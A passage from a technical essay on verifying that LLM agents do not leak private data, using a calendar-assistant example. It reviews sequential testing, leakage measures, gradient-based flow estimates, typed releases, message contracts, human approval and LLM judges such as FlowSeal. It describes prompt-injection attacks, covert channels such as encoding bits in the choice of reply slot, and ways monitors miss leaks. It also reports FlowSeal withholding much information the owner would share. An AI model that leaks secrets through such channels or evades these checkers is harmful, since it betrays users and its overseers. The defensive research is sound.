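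Their method, a sequential test, updates the evidence after each run. To decide whether a probability is above some value p, it compares how well p + ε and p − ε explain the results so far, and stops when one is far enough ahead. It assumes that the true probability is not between the two. Wang and colleagues extended the test to claims that involve several probabilities at once, and tried it on four cases:

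- the login check of GabFeed, a chat server, which takes longer or shorter depending on the secret key
- a program with several threads whose running times depend on a secret, which affects which thread finishes last and so what the program outputs
- the "dining cryptographers" protocol, which lets a group learn whether one of them paid for dinner without learning who
- a processor cache that replaces its contents at random to resist attacks, where the question was about performance

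They report correct answers in all four.

*Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties* (Ahmadian and Torfah, 2026) revisited these cases with a tool that estimates the size of a difference instead of returning only yes or no. The estimates show that both systems leak. For GabFeed, the probability of finishing within 100 steps differed by 0.248 between two keys. For the threaded program, the probability of one output differed by 0.111 with 10 threads and 0.153 with 50.

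One of their verdicts is less certain. GabFeed's estimated difference within 150 steps was 0.011, which they count as a leak because it exceeds the tolerance of 0.01. The estimate may be off by 0.01, so the true difference could be as small as 0.001.

Each of these estimates took 203,008 runs. Reducing the error by a factor of ten takes a hundred times as many, about 20 million. If each agent run costs a cent, the cost rises from about $2,000 to $200,000. A sequential test usually needs fewer runs, but it doesn't measure the size of the leak.

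### How much does a leak help an outsider?

Quantitative information flow measures a leak by how much it helps an outsider who is trying to learn the secret. One measure, Bayes vulnerability, is the probability that the outsider's best single guess is right. For a secret X, it is

max over x of P(X = x)

before the outsider sees anything. After seeing an output, it is the average over possible outputs y of

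max over x of P(X = x, given y).

Suppose interviews and ordinary meetings are equally common. Before the assistant replies, the contact guesses right half the time. If the assistant offers slot 11 on 90% of interview days and 10% of other days, the contact can guess "interview" after slot 11 and "ordinary meeting" after slot 10, and will be right 90% of the time. If the assistant chooses the slot by tossing a coin, the contact is still right half the time.

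Ahmadian and Torfah's logic, QHL, can express measures of leakage because it replaces "for all runs" and "there exists a run" with the minimum, maximum and average over runs. For example, the vulnerability of a password system is the maximum, over the attacker's guesses, of the average success rate over users. In a simulation with 10¹² possible passwords, some much more common than others, their tool used 37 million samples to estimate this vulnerability at 0.052, close to the true value of 0.050.

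The guarantee for averages is stronger than the one for maxima. For an average of values in a known range, a developer can use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate in advance how many runs are enough. For a maximum, the tool fits a curve to the largest values in the sample and extrapolates to the highest possible one. The curve is accurate only if the sample is large and the extreme values follow a suitable pattern, which a developer can't easily check.

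### No leaks in 3,000 runs

Agent developers often report seeing no leak in many test runs. If each run leaks with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no leak in N runs is (1 − p)ᴺ. With N = 3,000, this chance is 5% when p is about 0.1% and lower when p is higher, so the developer can be 95% confident that the leak rate is below about 0.1%. In general, this 95% upper limit is roughly 3/N.

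Ahmadian and Torfah's tool applies the same reasoning to yes-or-no properties. It stops at the first violation, or once it has seen enough clean runs to rule out a violation rate of ε or more at the chosen confidence level. With ε = 0.1% and 95% confidence, that takes 2,995 clean runs.

With a limit of 0.1%, an assistant that answered 1,000 emails a day could leak about once a day and still be within the limit. The limit also applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs. If one wording in a million makes the assistant reveal the interview, 3,000 random emails will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker needs to find it only once.

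The calculation also requires the tester to be able to tell whether each run leaked, so it doesn't apply to a leak through the choice of slot. There the tester would have to estimate the difference between two probabilities, which takes about 20 million runs with Ahmadian and Torfah's method to get within 0.1 percentage points.

Sampling missed a flow in one of their own experiments. They tested a controller for I2C, a standard link between chips, where the destination address affects the data line by design. A model checker had found this flow, but their tool, with a tolerance of 5%, reported none after 90,000 samples. They attribute the miss to how rarely the flow shows up in a run.

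### Measuring flow inside the model

The methods above treat the language model as a black box. *GIF* (Geometric Information Flow; Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the model's internals to estimate how strongly each part of the input influences each word of the output. The aim is to avoid the false alarms that coarse labels cause.

A language model turns each input token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. GIF uses mutual information, written I(U; Y), to measure how much the next token Y would reveal about a little random noise U if it were added to the embeddings of one passage, such as the calendar entry. Mutual information is 0 if U and Y are independent. In the slot example, where the assistant's choice matches the secret 90% of the time, the mutual information between the offer and the secret is 0.53 bits.

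Calculating I(U; Y) exactly would mean averaging the model's output over all possible noise. GIF approximates it using the Jacobian, a matrix that records how fast each of a network's outputs changes when each input changes slightly. Let J be the Jacobian from the passage's embeddings to the model's last internal layer, W the matrix that turns that layer into token scores, and p the list of token probabilities. GIF computes

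M = Jᵀ Wᵀ F W J, where F = diag(p) − p pᵀ.

F converts changes in scores into changes in probabilities. The eigenvalues λᵢ of M measure how strongly noise in different directions affects the next token. If the noise has variance τ, the theorem is

I(U; Y) ≤ ½ Σ log(1 + τλᵢ) + o(τ),

where o(τ) is an error that becomes negligible compared with τ as τ shrinks to 0. The proof has three steps:

1. Mutual information is the average distance between the output distribution with noise and the average of all such distributions. Replacing that average with the output distribution without noise can only make the result larger.
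2. For small noise, this distance is almost exactly a quadratic function of the noise, given by M. Its average is ½τ Σ λᵢ, apart from an error of o(τ).
3. The formula with logarithms differs from ½τ Σ λᵢ by at most a multiple of τ², which the error term absorbs.

The theorem needs one mild regularity assumption, which is that near the actual input, the error from treating the model as linear grows no faster than the square of the change in the input. The guarantee covers only one prompt, one passage and one next token, and it holds only as the noise approaches zero.

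A different calendar entry is not a tiny change. Suppose a network computes a score from the secret s, which is 1 for an interview and 0 otherwise:

score = 10 × max(0, s − 0.5) − 1.

Near s = 0 the score doesn't change, so J is 0 and GIF reports no flow. But replacing s = 0 with s = 1 raises the score from −1 to 4. If the assistant sends an acknowledgement with probability 1/(1 + e^(−score)), that probability rises from 27% to 98%. The theorem still holds because it covers only small changes around s = 0.

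In one of Štorek and colleagues' examples, an agent turned a user's private notes into a public comment that mentioned a neighbour's name but not the address. GIF assigned the address zero flow, which they describe as certifying that none occurred. The zero result shows only that tiny changes to the address would have had no effect.

Lean has checked the theorem, but Štorek and colleagues note that this verifies the mathematics, not any deployed model. Nobody has checked the regularity assumption for a particular model and prompt. In practice, GIF estimates Σ λᵢ by sending a few random vectors through the model, because computing M in full would take too much computation. The Lean proof assumes the accuracy guarantee for that method.

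### How well GIF finds leaks

The experiments use GIF to rank input tokens, not to count bits. For each action an agent took, Štorek and colleagues found the tokens that influenced it most and calculated what share of them belonged to an injected instruction or to private data. The table gives the probability that this share was higher in a random run where an attack or leak succeeded than in a random run where none did, based on the top 50 tokens and averaged over six models. Guessing would give 0.5.

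| Benchmark | GIF | Simpler gradient method | Attention-based method |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, prompt injection | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| MSB, prompt injection | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| AgentDAM, leaks of private data | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.57 |

GIF was weakest on private data, where its score fell to 0.64 with only the top five tokens. The simpler method, which measures only the effect on the score of the token the model produced, did almost as well as GIF. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from using gradients, not from the information-theoretic formula. The test also relied on the benchmarks' labels for which tokens were private or malicious, which a deployed harness wouldn't have.

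GIF may be most useful for choosing what a second model should review. Štorek and colleagues gave a language-model judge only the one to three most influential passages for each action. Its scores were between 0.97 and 1.22 times those of the same judge reading the whole run. With one passage, the judge used 63% to 73% fewer tokens on the two prompt-injection benchmarks, but only about a fifth fewer on AgentDAM, because AgentDAM's browser agents keep little history.

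The ranking hardly depended on which model GIF analysed. When Štorek and colleagues replaced the agent's model with Qwen 3 0.6B, which is about 200 times smaller than the largest model they tested, the judge's scores changed by less than one percentage point. Developers who can't access a model's internals could therefore still use GIF to find suspicious passages, but the theorem would then apply to the small model rather than the one that wrote the reply.

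## Can the step that approves a release be verified?

TA-security and similar definitions restrict how private data reaches an outsider, but not what the release step passes on. Someone must therefore specify what the release step may let out and show that it lets out nothing else.

### What a specification has to settle

*Declassification* (Sabelfeld and Sands, 2009) classifies release policies by what information is released, who releases it, where in the system, and when. The table applies these four criteria to the calendar assistant.

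| Question | A possible answer | The risk if the policy omits it |
|---|---|---|
| What? | whether Thursday is taken | the reply includes the interviewer's name |
| Who? | the owner sets the rule, and text from outsiders can't change it | the contact's email widens the release |
| Where? | only the release step, and only in replies to this contact | a web search carries the answer elsewhere |
| When? | once, after the contact asks about Thursday | the contact asks about every slot in the month |

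The policy H → D → L mainly restricts where information is released. A rule like the purpose condition for the scheduling assistant restricts what is released. It requires two calendars that give the same approved answer to look the same to the contact. Self-composition and induction can prove such a rule for ordinary code. But if the approved answer is the whole entry, the rule holds trivially, so a person still has to judge whether the answer is acceptable.

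Agents use four main kinds of release step, and a proof covers less of the decision in each successive row.

| Release step | What a proof can establish | What remains a matter of trust |
|---|---|---|
| fixed function with few outputs | what each answer depends on, and a limit on the bits released | that the function and the number of uses are acceptable |
| typed value checked by code | that the value has the right form and goes only to the right place | the reason the model chose that value |
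| approval by a person | that the message sent is the one the person approved | the person's attention and judgment |
| judgment by a language model | that nothing goes out without a verdict | the verdict |

### A fixed function with few outputs

Suppose the release step is a short program that returns one of eight fixed replies. Channel capacity is the most information, on average, that a program's output can carry about its secret input. *Model Counting Modulo Theories* (2015) proves that it is at most log₂ N bits for a program with N possible outputs, because an output can't reveal more than the uncertainty about the output itself, which is at most log₂ N bits. The eight-reply program therefore has a capacity of at most 3 bits. This limit doesn't depend on how likely each secret is, as *Quantitative Information Flow* (2010) notes, so the developer needn't guess what is usually in the calendar.

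Twenty such releases can form 8²⁰ = 2⁶⁰ different sequences, so together they carry up to 60 bits, enough for any 18-digit number. How close they come to that limit depends on what chooses the replies. A program that answers "Is Thursday taken?" twenty times reveals one bit in total if the calendar doesn't change. A language model that has read the owner's files could choose replies that encode any 60 bits from them.

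The count of outputs must include everything the contact can observe. If the assistant sometimes doesn't reply, there are nine outcomes, and the limits rise to 3.17 bits for one release and 63.4 for twenty. Differences in reply time would raise them further.

The 3-bit limit is also an average, and a rare answer can reveal more. *Quantifying Dynamic Leakage* (2019) describes a program whose two outputs have probabilities 0.875 and 0.125. The first reveals 0.19 bits and the second 3 bits, although the capacity of any program with two outputs is at most 1 bit. The same numbers arise if exactly one of eight slots is taken, all equally likely, and the contact asks about the first. "Free" rules out only that slot, while "taken" reveals which of the eight is taken.

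A limit on guessing is easier to interpret. For each reply y, the probability that the secret is x and the reply is y is never more than the probability that the secret is x. Adding up the probability of the best guess for each of N possible replies shows that the contact's chance of guessing right grows at most N-fold. With eight possible replies, a chance of 1 in 1,000 can rise to at most 8 in 1,000. After twenty such releases the factor is 2⁶⁰, so the limit no longer restricts the contact's chance, and the policy also has to cap the number of releases.

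### Typed values checked by trusted code

Many tasks need values that a developer can't list in advance, such as a file path. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, describes a system, CXI, in which a model may propose such a value but only trusted code can approve it. The code puts the value into a standard form, checks it against trusted data and issues a typed release for one field of one tool call. For example, a path found in an error log may fill the field for the file to edit, but the log's contents can't determine which tool is called or count as approval for the change. A final gate also checks that the call is authorised and that its exact effect matches what was authorised. If anything changes after these checks, the gate rejects the call.

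These releases protect integrity, so they are a form of endorsement, like the wrappers in LLMbda. In 400 code-editing episodes, no unauthorised call ran.

| Outcome | Episodes |
|---|---|
| task completed safely | 231 |
| CXI could not parse the model's output | 73 |
| no authorisation for the proposed effect | 61 |
| authorised and run, but the task failed | 35 |

In a separate set of 720 AgentDojo episodes, the gate admitted 204 calls, none of them unauthorised. The models did propose unauthorised values, in 196 of 300 cases in one adversarial test. But the policy defines what counts as unauthorised, so these results show that the gate enforced the policy and don't show whether the policy was right.

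The same design could protect secrets, but less completely. If a type allows any half-hour slot in a 40-hour week, there are 80 possible values, so one value carries at most about 6.3 bits. The type check can't detect whether the model offered slot 11 instead of slot 10 because of the interview. Where possible, trusted code should compute the value from the approved facts, so that the typed release is a fixed function of those facts.

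### Contracts that stay attached to a message

*MNC* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) introduces Minimum-Necessary Communication, which applies typed releases to private data that agents pass to one another. Each release has a contract that specifies its purpose, recipient, permitted fields and lifetime, where it may go next, and whether an agent may store it in memory. In the paper's scheduling example, an agent that knows why its user is busy may tell a coordinator only whether a time is feasible or which slot it selected. The contract lasts for one turn and forbids forwarding and storage.

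The application supplies a finite set of possible messages. The system discards those that break the contract or don't contain enough for the task, and sends the remaining message with the lowest estimated risk. Anything derived from that message inherits its contract, which can be made stricter but not looser.

Xu and colleagues tested each policy on 200 scenarios from MAGPIE, a benchmark in which agents with private constraints must cooperate. They ran every scenario on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, for a total of 600 runs per policy. Five automated attackers tried to infer the private facts, first from the public result alone and then also from the agents' internal messages, tool calls, logs and memory. The last column shows how much the internal data raised the accuracy of the most successful attacker.

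| Policy | Tasks completed | Attacker's gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| agents share everything | 37.3% | 32.6 |
| a declassifier rewrites the text | 32.5% | 6.3 |
| only fixed, short receipts | 52.8% | 3.5 |
| contracts | 56.7% | 3.5 |
| contracts and a cumulative limit | 47.3% | 2.6 |

Most of the privacy gain comes from sending short, fixed messages, since receipts alone did as well as contracts. Contracts matter more after delivery. In a separate test, each system released the same text, and the agents then tried to forward, log or store it, or to read it after it had expired. The text-only declassifier, which has no control over later use, let 99.9% of these forbidden uses through. Contracts let through 0.4% and still delivered 99.6% of legitimate messages. They don't protect text outside the monitored system, so an outside contact can still forward an email.

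The cumulative limit caps the total estimated risk of all messages sent so far. With a strict limit of 0.1, agents completed 42.1% of tasks and the attacker gained 1.2 points. With a limit of 1.0, agents completed 56.7% and the attacker gained 4.8 points. Raising the limit to 2.0 increased the leak, but agents completed no more tasks. The cumulative limit resembles the 60-bit count for fixed replies, but it adds up risk estimates instead of counting bits, so the total is only as reliable as the estimator.

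Some tasks can't be done with a harmless receipt. In 400 cases that required evidence derived from private data, contracts reduced the share of cases exposing forbidden information from 58.4% to 4.2%, but task completion fell from 86.5% to 68.4%. Letting a trusted broker do the private computation and adding the cumulative limit raised completion to 80.4% and lowered exposure to 1.6%. The broker handled 41.6% of the cases.

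### Approval by a person

A person can judge a message that no fixed rule anticipated, and a harness can then prove that the message sent is the one the person approved. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime for long-lived agents that asks a person to approve a one-time release when sensitive data would go to a recipient that policy permits only conditionally. The approval covers one operation by one process, with a fixed recipient, exact contents, particular versions of the source data and a deadline. If the agent changes a word of the message after approval, or someone edits a calendar entry it was based on, the approval no longer applies.

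Sending the email uses up the approval. If the runtime crashes and can't determine whether the email went out, it treats the approval as used and doesn't resend automatically. The calendar entry keeps its secret label throughout, so the next reply needs its own approval. Zhang doesn't claim noninterference, and the runtime doesn't control what recipients do with the data.

In tests on 33 tasks, the full runtime passed the safety check on every task, and none of its 119 actions were unauthorised. A simple wrapper that asked for confirmation before running a tool passed on 13 tasks, and 20 of its 64 actions were unauthorised. But a version of the runtime without approvals at the lowest level also passed on all 33, so the tests are weak evidence of how much those approvals help. The tasks used scripted plans, so they also don't measure whether a real person would notice a leak.

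TO-security requires that the approver could have seen the information before releasing it, but no definition can require the person to have read it carefully. The approval screen should at least show the exact message, because a summary written by the agent could omit the sensitive part. Even a careful person sees only one run, so they miss a leak through the choice of slot. Approval therefore works best when a rule already limits that choice.

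### A language model as the judge

A second language model can review free text without interrupting the owner. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) presents FlowSeal, which tracks which protected records an agent may have used. When the agent tries to send something to an unknown recipient, code outside the agent sends only the relevant records and the proposed text to a separate model, which returns SAFE or BLOCKED.

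The theorem states that the agent can't send content derived from a protected record to an unauthorised recipient unless the checker wrongly returns SAFE. The proof shows that the agent can't skip the check, assuming the code intercepts every outgoing call. It doesn't limit how often the checker is wrong, so the evidence that the checker judges content correctly is experimental.

Shim and colleagues tested 105 scenarios three times each. Three new attacks extracted 43.8% to 75.6% of the private items from an agent protected by an elaborate prompt, but 0.5% to 2.3% from one protected by FlowSeal. Across all eight attacks, the highest extraction rate against FlowSeal was 3.3%. In a smaller test with real Gmail and Notion accounts, one attack extracted 34.7% of items from an agent with an existing defence and none from one with FlowSeal.

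They also removed parts of FlowSeal and repeated one of the attacks.

| Version | Private items leaked | Harmless requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| complete | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| checker approves everything | 24.9% | 79.4% |
| checker blocks everything | 1.3% | 0% |
| no interception of tool calls | 28.4% | 81.2% |
| no privacy guidance for the agent | 8.8% | 74.4% |

The last row qualifies the paper's claim that the guidance isn't critical to security. Leaks rose from 0.5% to 8.8% when the agent no longer tried to cooperate, even though the checker stayed in place. The checker's error rate therefore depends on what the agent sends it. The row for blocking everything is also odd, because no protected text should have reached an unknown recipient. Either some text took another route or the model that scored the leaks made mistakes.

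FlowSeal also withholds much of the information it could appropriately share. In tests where the owner would agree if asked, it delivered only 32.7% of the requested information, compared with 61.0% to 85.6% for the prompt-based defences. It asked for consent an average of 0.71 times per run, compared with about once for the others.

Shim and colleagues designed their new attacks against earlier defences and excluded prompt injection, so an attacker who studied FlowSeal might achieve higher leak rates than those reported. Even if the error rate is reliable, the risk grows with the number of messages. If a checker approves 1% of leaking messages, the chance that at least one of twenty such messages gets through can be as high as 20%. The checker also misses information leaked by the choice between harmless offers, as a person would.

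In Agent libOS, by contrast, a classifier may block an automatic permission or trigger human review, but it can never grant a missing permission. A wrong verdict can therefore cause delays or reduce usefulness, but it can't cause a leak by itself. This is the better role for a model when the secret matters, though a rule or a person must then approve every release.

### Who writes the policy?

All four kinds of release step need a policy, and writing one takes a lot of detailed work. Santos-Grueiro's policies covered 24 kinds of action with 149 fields in total. An audit of the first versions found 18 problems, nine of them severe. For example, some policies accepted approval written in ordinary language or treated content that could change a program's behaviour as plain data. The final versions had no problems that would block their use, but Santos-Grueiro cautions that policies written by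 others would still need review. In Minimum-Necessary Communication, the application's developer must supply the possible messages, the test of whether each is sufficient and the risk estimate. A message is therefore "minimum-necessary" only compared with the other messages the developer supplied.

A language model could quickly draft much of this from tool descriptions and the owner's request, and code can check some of its work. Progent, a system that Zhang discusses, automatically applies a proposed change to its rules if it can verify that the change only narrows them, and requires approval for any expansion. If a change makes the rules too strict, people notice because tasks are blocked.

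Mistakes that make a policy too permissive are harder to notice, because a reviewer has to spot what is missing. In Moon and Varshney's experiment, a model left a field empty and so produced a rule that checked nothing, which shows that even a verified policy can have this fault. A safe default helps. CXI rejects any call with an unclassified field, so an omission stops a task, whereas a forgotten label in Microsoft's framework may leak data.

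The model should draft the policy using only the owner's request and the tool descriptions, before it opens any private data. If it reads the contact's email first, the contact can influence the rules. If it reads the calendar first, the rules may depend on the interview, and even automatically narrowing the policy could reveal the interview through what the assistant stops sending. In the calendar example, the owner could then review a single sentence: "Tell this contact, once, whether Thursday is taken."
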